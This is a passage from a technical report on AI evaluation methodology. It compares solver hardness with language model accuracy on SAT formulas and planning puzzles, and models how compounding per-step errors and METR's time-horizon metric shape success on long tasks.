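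Five other CDCL solvers also needed more conflicts on the expanders, 7 to 227 times as many at 36 or more variables. But all six solvers rely on resolution. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026) reports that CryptoMiniSat, which detects parity constraints among the clauses and applies Gaussian elimination to them, solves Tseitin formulas efficiently. Gaussian elimination can make a very large difference. In *Proof Generation for CDCL Solvers Using Gauss-Jordan Elimination*, Soos and Bryant (2023) describe a parity formula that Kissat, a leading CDCL solver, had not finished after 16 hours. The expanders are therefore hard for solvers that rely on resolution, and the experiment tests whether language models resemble those solvers.

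### Accuracy on the two families

Verma gave the formulas to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 in the numeric format that SAT solvers read, and asked whether each one was satisfiable. Each model received 60 formulas from each Tseitin family, 60 random unsatisfiable formulas with density about 6, which took Glucose even less work than the ladders, and 60 random satisfiable formulas with density about 3. If the solver's order of difficulty carries over to models, each model should do clearly better on ladders than on expanders.

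| Share correct | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder minus expander, from unrounded figures | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |
| Random unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Pooled over the three models, the gap was +1.7 points (p = 0.74), which chance could easily produce. Across all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were right slightly more often when Glucose met more conflicts (correlation +0.15).

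The pooled figure averages large effects that cancel out, so it is easy to misread. The gaps for the two Llama models point in opposite directions, and each is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015 and p < 0.001). The shape of the graph evidently affected both models, but the amount of computation a solver needs did not predict how.

The low scores on random unsatisfiable formulas are evidence against using difficulty for a solver to predict difficulty for a model, since these formulas were the easiest for Glucose. The scores are consistent with longer formulas being harder for models, because a random unsatisfiable formula with 24 variables has about 144 clauses and an expander formula with as many variables has 64.

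The scores are also hard to interpret because every Tseitin formula in the test was unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy was just how often it answered "unsatisfiable". Random guessing would score 50%, and only Llama 4 on the expanders did better, by three points. Anything in the text that biases a model towards one verdict could produce a gap, including the short clauses at the corners of the ladders. Mistral Large 3 also gave no usable verdict on 29% of all its prompts. Verma counted these as errors, so part of its gap may come from which prompts it failed to answer.

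### Renaming variables and reordering clauses

A second experiment varied only the surface form of pigeonhole formulas, which assert that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. These formulas are unsatisfiable, and resolution proofs of this grow exponentially with n. Verma took the five formulas with three to seven holes and made 15 versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and literals. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or how long its shortest resolution proof is.

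Llama 3.3 was right on all five original formulas but on only about 7% of the rewritten ones, and its accuracy fell by at least 87 points for every formula. Its verdicts therefore depended heavily on how the formula was written. Llama 4's accuracy hardly changed, but it had got all five originals wrong, so its accuracy could not have fallen. It improved only on the smallest formula, where it answered a third of the rewritten versions correctly. Its results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether it is robust to rewriting.

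Llama 3.3 may have recognised the standard way of listing a pigeonhole formula. To check, Verma made 48 satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. The model wrongly classified nine of them as unsatisfiable, compared with one of 48 random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. This suggests some recognition, but not enough to establish that recognition is the explanation.

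Renaming can also change a solver's running time enormously, as Gent and Walsh found when they reshuffled their worst formula. But a complete solver that finishes gives the same answer for every version, while Llama 3.3's answer changed.

The sensitivity extends beyond pigeonhole formulas. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* tested four reasoning models on 2-SAT and found that shuffling the clauses changed accuracy in all four families where it compared the two orders, and raised it in one. Writing the clauses as short stories instead of in fixed sentence patterns lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

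### Token use and solver cost

A model could reason longer about the formulas that are hard for a solver and still get them wrong, and accuracy might not show this similarity. Verma therefore compared the number of tokens in each response.

| Model and token limit | Median tokens, expander | Median tokens, ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 555 | 557 |
| Llama 4 | 1,222.5 | 1,387 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 16,384 | 8,385 | 9,998 |
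| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 32,768, larger formulas | 19,976 | 17,889 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra is a reasoning model, and at the lower limit it generated more text for the ladders, which are easier for Glucose. At the higher limit the order reversed, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). It generated the most text for the random unsatisfiable formulas. In the run with the lower limit, all 28 of its responses that contained a verdict reached the limit, and fewer than 4% were correct. The medians leave out responses that reached the limit, so they understate the length of the longest attempts.

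Other experiments do find a link between token use and solver effort. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what each person drinks, owns or does. Accuracy fell as Z3, a widely used constraint solver, ran into more conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and its token use levelled off above 30 conflicts. *SMTrap* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models produce longer outputs as Z3 conflicts increase on Sudoku and similar grid puzzles.

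The grids in *ZebraLogic* ranged from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, however, so the number of possible arrangements ranged from 4 to about 10¹⁷. Larger grids bring longer clue lists and more cells to fill in correctly, as well as more conflicts. Differences in size can produce a correlation with conflicts. Among expander formulas, Nemotron's token use had a correlation of 0.33 with Glucose's conflicts, which vanished once Verma controlled for formula length. The link in the grid puzzles may be real, but nobody can attribute it to hardness for the solver without holding size fixed.

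### How far the negative result reaches

The 51-fold gap in solver effort occurs at about 60 variables, but the model accuracy results come from formulas with 12 to 30 variables. In that range the measured gap was only about 3.5-fold (113 conflicts against 33 at 24 variables). No one has tested whether formulas that are harder for the solver are also harder for models at sizes where the solver gap is large.

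A 3.5-fold gap is still a useful test. In the earlier example of a solver with a fixed budget, where the logarithm of the computation needed had a standard deviation of one doubling, multiplying that computation by 3.5 would cut the solved share from 50% to about 4%. A model that searched like a CDCL solver and was near the limit of its ability should therefore have shown a large gap in scores in the predicted direction. Scores mostly below 50% suggest that these models were not solving the formulas at all, in which case the experiment had no solving ability to measure.

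The panel is also narrow, with three models from two developers, none of them at the frontier in 2026. A fourth, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas, and Verma excluded it from the main analysis. With 60 formulas per family, a gap between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the experiment could detect only large effects. Because the models gave verdicts without an assignment or a proof, a correct answer may have been a guess.

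A stronger model might show no gap for the opposite reason. If it noticed the parity constraints and counted the odd nodes, ladders and expanders would be equally easy for it. We would therefore expect a gap near zero both from a model that guesses and from one that completely understands the problem.

### Evidence that structure matters to models

Jiang and Cai (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Clause Count*. They proposed the length of the shortest proof to explain why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. When they tested models on Tseitin families with matched numbers of clauses, the families still differed substantially in difficulty. The models also often had a strong bias towards one verdict that was not visible in their overall accuracy.

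Formulas with the same number of clauses can still differ in many other ways. A node with three edges requires four clauses of three literals each, and a node with four edges requires eight clauses of four literals each. With 96 clauses, the graph has 24 nodes and 36 variables if every node has three edges, but 12 nodes and 24 variables if every node has four. The second formula also has a third more literals to read. Verma notes that the number of variables, the input length and the clause length all varied between the families that Jiang and Cai compared.

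Their design can show that the number of clauses is not enough to predict how well a model will do, but not that proof length is the reason. The design with ladders and expanders comes closer to isolating proof length, but so far it shows only that three models' verdicts on small formulas did not track proof length. The two findings are compatible, since structure affected accuracy in both studies, though they differ on whether proof length explains the effect.

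The 2-SAT tests suggest that difficulty for a solver does not explain difficulty for a model, since every 2-SAT formula is easy for a solver. On 50-clause formulas from three satisfiable families, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b always correctly answered "satisfiable", but it gave valid assignments for 98%, 83% and 8% of the formulas, respectively. In the 8% family, most variables must be equal or opposite to another variable, and the model has to keep all of these links consistent.

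Results from newer models more strongly support a connection between what is hard for a solver and what is hard for a model. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to write proofs for 300 problems. Each inference could use at most five formulas already established or assumed in the proof, and a SAT solver checked that it followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 44%. Most of the best models did very well on problems that chain implications together. Tseitin, pigeonhole and counting problems, which are also classic hard families for resolution, were among the hardest. Problem size does not explain the pattern, since some of the easier families had larger problems.

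The same families are hard for solvers and models, but difficulty for models does not match solver running time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept only problems with a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, which a modern solver can find almost at once. Models still did poorly on Tseitin problems that no solver would take long to solve. The hard families may have in common a contradiction that depends on a count or a parity over the whole formula, which a model could miss in a small formula as well as in a large one.

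### An experiment that could decide

A better test would keep the Tseitin formulas but make five changes. The first is to join the two ends of each ladder into a ring. Every node then has three edges, so the ring and expander formulas have the same numbers of variables, clauses and literals. The ring formulas still have short proofs, because cutting only four edges splits the ring into two arcs.

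Second, each unsatisfiable formula would have a satisfiable partner on the same graph, and a model would score only if it judged both correctly, as in the paired test by Zhang and colleagues. Changing the charge of one node creates the partner. This replaces four clauses with four others of the same length and keeps the total number of negations the same.

Third, the evaluator would ask for a valid assignment or a checkable proof with each verdict. Fourth, the evaluator would rename and shuffle every formula several times and treat the results as repeated measurements of one formula. Fifth, the formulas would have 36 to 60 variables or more, where solver effort differs at least tenfold, and the models would have to be able to solve most of the ring formulas at that size. About 240 pairs per graph type would reduce the margin of error on a gap to about 9 points. The models would work without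 code, since otherwise they could pass the formula to a solver.

| How the model decides | Pairs correct, rings | Pairs correct, expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one fixed answer | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | about 25% | about 25% |
| Tries cases, like a resolution-based solver | high | falls steeply with size |
| Counts the odd nodes | high | high |

The evaluator could also move from rings to expanders gradually, by repeatedly picking two edges at random and exchanging their endpoints while keeping the graph connected. Every node keeps three edges, so density and length stay the same, but a CDCL solver should need more work as the number of exchanges grows. If a model's success fell as the exchanges increased, including on renamed versions, that would be good evidence that the amount of work a solver needs predicts where the model fails. If success stayed high, the evaluator could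 tell from the model's proofs whether it had found the parity argument.

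## Hardness parameters for planning tasks

Agents have to choose a series of actions, so controlling the difficulty of their evaluations requires hardness parameters for planning tasks as well as for formulas. The two obvious candidates, the number of objects and the length of the shortest plan, are easy to raise. But a long plan doesn't necessarily make a task hard, and a good planning program can take hours on a task with a short one.

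### States, actions and plans

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task by its possible states, its actions, an initial state and a set of goal states. An action is applicable in a state if the rules allow it there, and taking it leads to another state. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is applicable in the state where it is taken and the last one reaches a goal state. A task is solvable if it has a valid plan.

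Planning programs, or planners, usually read tasks in STRIPS, a form in which a state is a set of facts. In the version that Bylander (1994) analysed, the initial state is a finite set of facts true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it adds or deletes.

Blocksworld is the standard small example. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the agent moves one block at a time. It can move a block only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose block c is on block a, block b is on the table beside them, and the goal is a tower with a on b and b on c. Moving c to the table has two preconditions: c is on a, and c is clear. The move adds the facts that c is on the table and a is clear, and deletes the fact that c is on a.

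The agent could also start by moving c onto b or b onto c. The shortest plan has three moves: c to the table, b onto c, and a onto b.

### Candidate parameters

This example has three objects, and its shortest plan has three moves. The branching, the number of applicable actions in a state, is also three at the start.

The two goals interact because work on one can undo the other. If an agent moves c away and puts a on b first, it has to take a off again before it can put b on c. If it starts by putting b on c, it buries a under both of them. Either way it makes five moves instead of three, and the two extra moves are one possible measure of the interaction.

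Constraint or resource tightness is how much the rules restrict the agent's options. If the blocks, starting position and goal stay the same but the table has space for only two stacks, the agent can reach just four arrangements of the three blocks. The goal is not one of them, so the task has no solution.

Enlarging a puzzle usually changes several of these properties at once. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives how the shortest plan grows in four puzzles that evaluators often use. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own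 agent is there too.

| Puzzle | Size N | Shortest plan | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Blocks | Proportional to N at worst | at most 10 | at most 20 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | 35 | 120 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 31 | 1,023 |
| River Crossing | Pairs | Depends on N and the boat | 11, boat for three | at most 17, boat for four |

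Tower of Hanoi has by far the longest plans, but a simple rule produces them. On odd-numbered moves, the agent moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed rotation. On even-numbered moves, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The rule gives all 1,023 moves for ten disks without search.

River Crossing with a boat for four is similar. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the agent repeats this until everyone is across. No pair separates, so the safety rule never matters, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three cannot carry two pairs together. Five pairs can still get across in 11 crossings, but only if the agent splits pairs up in the right order.

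Tasks with high branching can also be easy. An agent can deliver ten parcels to ten rooms in about 3.6 million orders, and if the deliveries don't affect one another, every order works.

### Random planning tasks

Researchers have looked for a planning counterpart of clause density since the 1990s. Bylander generated random tasks and varied the number of actions per state variable (a fact that can be true or false). Rintanen (2004) recounts in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* that these tasks went from almost surely unsolvable to almost surely solvable as the number of actions grew. The opposite happens in SAT as clauses are added, because each clause removes possible solutions, while each action in a planning task adds possible routes to the goal.

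Away from the switch between unsolvable and solvable tasks, Bylander needed only very simple methods. When actions were scarce, checking for a goal that no action could achieve was usually enough to show that no plan existed. When actions were plentiful, a program that moved straight towards the goal, without searching, found a plan. Bylander did not examine the harder tasks in between.

Rintanen found a flaw in the way Bylander generated tasks. In Rintanen's version, each action has three preconditions and two effects, and the goal reverses the initial value of every variable. With n variables and three actions per variable, a random action has a 1 in n chance of achieving a particular goal, so the chance that none of the 3n actions does so is about 5%. On average, about one goal cannot be achieved with 20 variables, and about ten cannot with 200. At any fixed ratio of actions to variables,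 large tasks therefore almost never have a plan, for the trivial reason that some goal is not an effect of any action. SAT does not have this problem, because a variable that appears in no clause does not make a formula harder to satisfy.

Rintanen tried two fixes. Model C requires that at least one action can make each variable true and at least one can make it false. Model A also spreads the effects evenly over all the variables. With 20 variables, or about a million states, the share of solvable instances in Model A reached 100% just above six actions per variable, while in Model C it was still about 99% at nine.

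The experiment compared three planners, SP, FF and LPG, on solvable tasks, and SP did best overall. SP translates a task into SAT and passes it to a clause-learning solver, while FF and LPG search using estimates of the distance to the goal. Difficulty seemed to peak at about 2 actions per variable in Model A and 2.5 in Model C, judging by SP's running time and by how many tasks FF and LPG left unsolved after ten minutes. FF's average time peaked at a slightly higher ratio, but that average excludes unsolved tasks.

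These peaks lie near the beginning of the switch, whereas the peak for random 3-SAT is near its midpoint. At the lowest ratios, Rintanen had to test up to 50,000 random tasks to collect a few hundred solvable ones. The comparison with SAT is incomplete because none of the three planners had a general way to recognise an unsolvable task. The experiment shows that tasks get easier as actions become plentiful, but it is only a presumption that they are also easy when actions are scarce. For tasks with 40 and 60 variables, Rintanen could not completely check which ones were solvable.

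Planning also differs from SAT in its worst case. A satisfying assignment is never longer than the list of variables, but the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the task's description, as in Tower of Hanoi. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete problems such as SAT.

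### Navigation and scheduling tasks

Rintanen pointed out in a talk that almost all the standard planning benchmarks of the time had simple polynomial-time solutions, and people had made them difficult by adding packages and aircraft until there were thousands of state variables. Random tasks can be hard with only 20 variables, but they do not resemble anything an agent would be asked to do.

*Parametrized Families of Hard Planning Problems from Phase Transitions* (Rieffel, Venturelli and colleagues, 2014) builds more recognisable tasks from two graph problems with known phase transitions. In the navigation tasks, the planner must find a route that visits every site exactly once, moving only between linked sites. The scheduling tasks are a form of graph colouring in which each job needs a time slot and two jobs that use the same resource cannot have the same slot.

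The navigation tasks separate tightness from the other parameters unusually well. The evaluator changes only the probability that two sites are linked. With n sites, every valid plan has exactly n actions. Every action has two preconditions and n + 1 effects regardless of which sites are linked, so the formal description also stays about the same length.

As the link probability rose, the tasks went from unsolvable to solvable. The change was already sharp at 40 sites, where it occurred at a probability of about 0.125, or roughly five links per site. FF's median running time peaked in the same region, and tasks on both sides of it were much easier.

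Rieffel and colleagues then generated 5,000 tasks at the transition for each of 13 sizes, from 16 to 40 sites. The median running time of each of the four planners they compared grew exponentially with the number of sites, even among solvable tasks. FF's estimates of the distance to the goal helped little, because every plan for a given task has the same length. In a task with n sites, a partial route with m visits is either n − m steps from the goal or a dead end, and the estimate often doesn't distinguish between the two.

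They also reviewed an earlier Blocksworld study by Slaney and Thiébaux, who found transitions at certain ratios of goal towers to blocks. That study used a search method designed for Blocksworld, so its results may not carry over to general planners. None of this work tested language models, and the results on Tseitin formulas are a reason not to assume that the same problems are hard for models and planners.

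### The Illusion of Thinking

The difference between long plans and hard ones became part of a public dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on the four puzzles in the table above. They increased the number of disks, checkers, pairs or blocks, collected 25 answers at each size, and checked every move in a simulator. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

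Accuracy collapsed to near zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. Reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than ordinary models, but their accuracy collapsed too. Near the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although most were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

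The number of moves a puzzle requires did not predict where a model would fail across different types of puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and with ten disks it made about 100 correct moves before its first error. In River Crossing it failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and got no further than about move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. They used size to compare results within one type of puzzle and cautioned against using it to compare different types.

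### Replies and later results

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection was that the output limit ruled out a full list of moves for 13 or more disks. At ten tokens per move, the list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. Some models had also written that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

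But most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255. A model that only cut its answer short would have got those early moves right.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

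Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct for the larger sizes. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong on tasks with no solution. They removed these tasks from the revised version and noted that most models had already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people, and ran each ten times. Gemini reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. These versions were at or near the limit of solvability, since a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. The limit for a boat for two is three pairs, but Gemini solved that version easily, perhaps because it is the classic form of the puzzle. Tightness therefore explains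 these results much better than size does, but not completely.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. In a small number of trials, nearly all the programs were correct. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, which is a common programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out by hand. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because their original test measured that second ability. The version with code is more relevant for an agent that will have a code interpreter in deployment.

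Another problem with Blocksworld was that the prompt asked for the shortest plan, but the checker accepted any valid one. Finding a nearly shortest plan takes linear time, while finding a shortest one is NP-hard, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a much harder task than the one it was graded on.

Later models get further on these puzzles. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi tasks unaided, and 91% when a system of agents built on the model translated each task into PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks, and passed it to a planner. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* still reports abrupt drops in success on nine puzzles, often of more than 50%, in tests of six models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The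 puzzle sizes at which early-2025 models failed are therefore out of date, but success can still fall sharply as a puzzle grows.

### Estimating plan length with h_add

Tower of Hanoi has a formula for the length of its shortest plan, but most tasks do not, and an exact search soon takes too much computation. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared ways to estimate plan length without solving the task. The best was h_add, a classical heuristic that assumes actions never delete facts. The paper's version counts the rounds of actions needed to make each unmet goal true and adds up these counts.

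In the Blocksworld example, the first round includes putting b on c, which meets one goal, and moving c off a, which clears a. Since no fact stops being true, a can go onto b in the second round. The estimate is 1 + 2 = 3, which happens to be exact.

Debnath and colleagues measured how well each estimate ranked tasks by the length of their shortest plan in three domains, or kinds of task. They used rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

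| Estimate | Blocksworld | Logistics | Renamed Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_add | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Number of objects | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In Logistics, where trucks deliver packages, h_add was no better than counting the unmet goals. All the unmet goals in a Logistics task first become true in the same round, so the two measures always rank the tasks the same way.

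The correlation of 0.93 applies only to fairly short plans. To find the true plan lengths, Debnath and colleagues used an exhaustive search that stopped after 12 steps or 5,000 states, and they left out every task it didn't solve. This removed 37% of the Blocksworld tasks, probably including many of the hardest. The median plan among the rest had four moves, and 15 of the 126 tasks started with their goal already met.

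Ranking tasks well by plan length is also not the same as ranking them well by difficulty. For a Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, h_add gives 8 under the usual encoding, because each round uncovers one more disk, while the shortest plan has 255 moves. h_add would still order different sizes of this puzzle correctly, but it could not order the navigation tasks of Rieffel and colleagues by difficulty when they are the same size. Every site in those tasks counts as reachable in the first round, so h_add equals n for every task with n sites, whether easy, hard or unsolvable.

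On 60 Blocksworld tasks, Debnath and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between the number of objects and the number of states that a second planner examined, which is a measure of search effort. They did not report this correlation for h_add. An evaluator can therefore use h_add to sort short tasks by plan length, but needs another measure of how much search they require.

### Renaming facts and actions

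Renaming the facts and actions in a task does not change its structure, so h_add and the shortest plan stay the same. Debnath and colleagues tested whether a model's success also stays the same. They took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names, including those of actions and predicates (words such as "on" and "clear" that state facts), with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5-72B produced the plans, and a program checked each one by carrying it out.

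| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 27 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 25 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 19 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 16 |

The model never refused to answer. Its plans failed more often because they contained more malformed or inapplicable actions. The tasks were otherwise identical, so the new names must have caused the difference, unless it was due to chance. Renaming the variables in a formula had a similar effect on some models.

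The size of the effect is uncertain. With 40 tasks, the 95% interval is 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version. In another test by Debnath and colleagues, the same model solved 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a renamed set. The model did no worse on the renamed set, but this comparison is weaker because the two sets contained different tasks.

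Newer models vary widely in how well they plan when the names in a task are meaningless. La Malfa and colleagues tested two such domains, one based on Blocksworld and the other on Logistics. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of the tasks in each, while GPT-5.4 solved 33% of the Blocksworld tasks and 7% of the Logistics tasks. The meaningless names cannot fully explain GPT-5.4's low scores, because it also solved only 49% of Logistics tasks with ordinary names. A language model graded the plans against reference answers, and when it graded GPT-5.4's answers three times, the scores varied by 6 to 10 points. It is safer to grade with a program that carries out each plan, as in the test by Debnath and colleagues.

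### Parameters an evaluator can defend

| Parameter | How to set it | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Directly | Count them | Text length, states and plan length usually grow too |
| Shortest plan length | Use a formula, or generate tasks and select | Exact search, or h_add for a rough order | A long plan may follow a simple rule |
| Branching | Add or remove actions | Count the applicable actions in each state | Most of the choices may work |
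| Interacting goals | Choose which goals to combine | Extra moves when the agent finishes one goal at a time | No common scale across domains |
| Tightness | Change links, time slots or boat capacity | Share of tasks that a complete planner can solve | The number of valid plans and the share of unsolvable tasks change too |

Tightness is the easiest parameter to defend as a measure of how hard it is to find a plan, provided the evaluator keeps the number of objects, the plan length and the wording fixed, as the navigation tasks allow. Plan length is a defensible measure of how long an agent can continue without a mistake if each step is easy to choose, as in River Crossing with a boat for four. An evaluator who raises tightness and plan length together cannot tell which caused a failure. Other candidates are the amount an agent has to keep track of and the dependence of later steps on earlier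 ones, but these often grow with plan length.

Evaluations that vary tightness should also score solvable and unsolvable tasks separately. The systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. A combined success rate would be misleading for such systems, as it was for the model that always answered "satisfiable". Evaluators should use a complete planner to check whether each task is solvable before scoring a model on it. This would have caught the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

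Difficulty also depends on how the agent has to act. In the same tests, the best system solved 78% of solvable tasks when it submitted a whole plan. When agents acted step by step and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, the best solved 40%. Acting step by step did not have to be harder, because the agents could have asked for the full task description, worked out a plan and then carried it out. Most failed attempts ended with an inapplicable action, and agents changed the state far more often than they checked it.

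## Accumulated error and abrupt collapse in long tasks

An agent that acts step by step can fail at any step, so its success rate should fall as tasks get longer, even if no step is harder than the one before. An abrupt collapse is a steeper fall than these accumulated errors would produce. On the best-known set of software tasks, success falls more gradually than accumulated errors alone would suggest, but in some small simulated tasks it falls much faster.

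### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent makes a fatal error at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps. It completes a task of L steps with probability

P(success) = (1 − ε)^L

With a per-step error rate of ε = 1%, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. The success rate falls below 50% at 69 steps. Halving ε doubles that length to 138 steps.

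Only errors that the agent fails to repair count towards ε. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten has an ε of 0.1%, so its chance of completing a task falls to 50% at 693 steps.

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step of a task, given no failure so far. Here it is ε at every step. A constant hazard has two consequences that an evaluator can check without knowing ε. First, the task length at which the success rate is 10% is about 22 times the length at which it is 90%. Second, doubling the length squares the success rate, which lowers it by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%. If doubling a task's length lowers an agent's success rate by more than 25 points, and the excess is too large to be chance, the hazard is not constant.

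### How a smooth decline can look like a cliff

The curve looks much steeper if the evaluator plots it against a variable that rapidly increases the number of steps. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* applies the compounding formula to puzzles of size N by replacing L with the length of the shortest solution. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles that length. The table assumes an error rate of 1% per move.

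| Disks | Moves | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 4 | 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The error rate per move is the same at every size, but success falls from 86% with four disks to 8% with eight. An evaluator who tested only those two sizes might wrongly conclude that the model had hit a limit.

All-or-nothing scoring contributes to the abrupt collapse. If the evaluator scored single moves instead of whole puzzles, the model would get 99% at every size. All-or-nothing scoring can also make progress between models look sudden. On a 50-step task, a model with 90% accuracy per step succeeds 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 95% accuracy and 61% for one with 99%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this concern in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023)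 about reports that models suddenly gain abilities as they get larger.

All-or-nothing scoring is still appropriate when a company needs the whole task done correctly, because it measures the share of tasks completed in full. But a steep curve in those scores isn't enough to infer that something inside the model has changed abruptly.

### Correlated errors

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads its instructions may get many steps wrong in one run and none in the next. At a fixed average error rate, this clustering makes long tasks fail later than they would if errors were independent.

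If a task has two steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and the errors are independent, both steps succeed in 81% of runs. If the errors always occur together, 10% of runs contain both and the other 90% are flawless. With ten steps, 35% of runs are flawless if the errors are independent, and 90% if they always occur together.

Partial correlation has a similar effect. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 20% risk at each step. The average risk per step is still 10%, but the agent completes 55% of ten-step tasks instead of 35%. The hazard also declines as a task goes on, even though the agent becomes no more careful, because runs on the risky tasks drop out. It falls from 10% at the first step to about 2% at the eleventh, since a run that has survived ten steps is probably on one of the safe tasks.

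Errors that tend to occur together therefore can't explain a decline steeper than the compounding formula predicts. Mistakes after an agent's first fatal error can't explain it either, because the run has already failed. For the decline to be that steep, the hazard has to rise, either during a task or because longer tasks have harder steps.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measure of how success falls with task length comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the horizon a measure of difficulty and notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

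To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the agent's ability, and b is the steepness of the decline. The 50% and 80% horizons are the values of t at which p is 50% and 80%, respectively.

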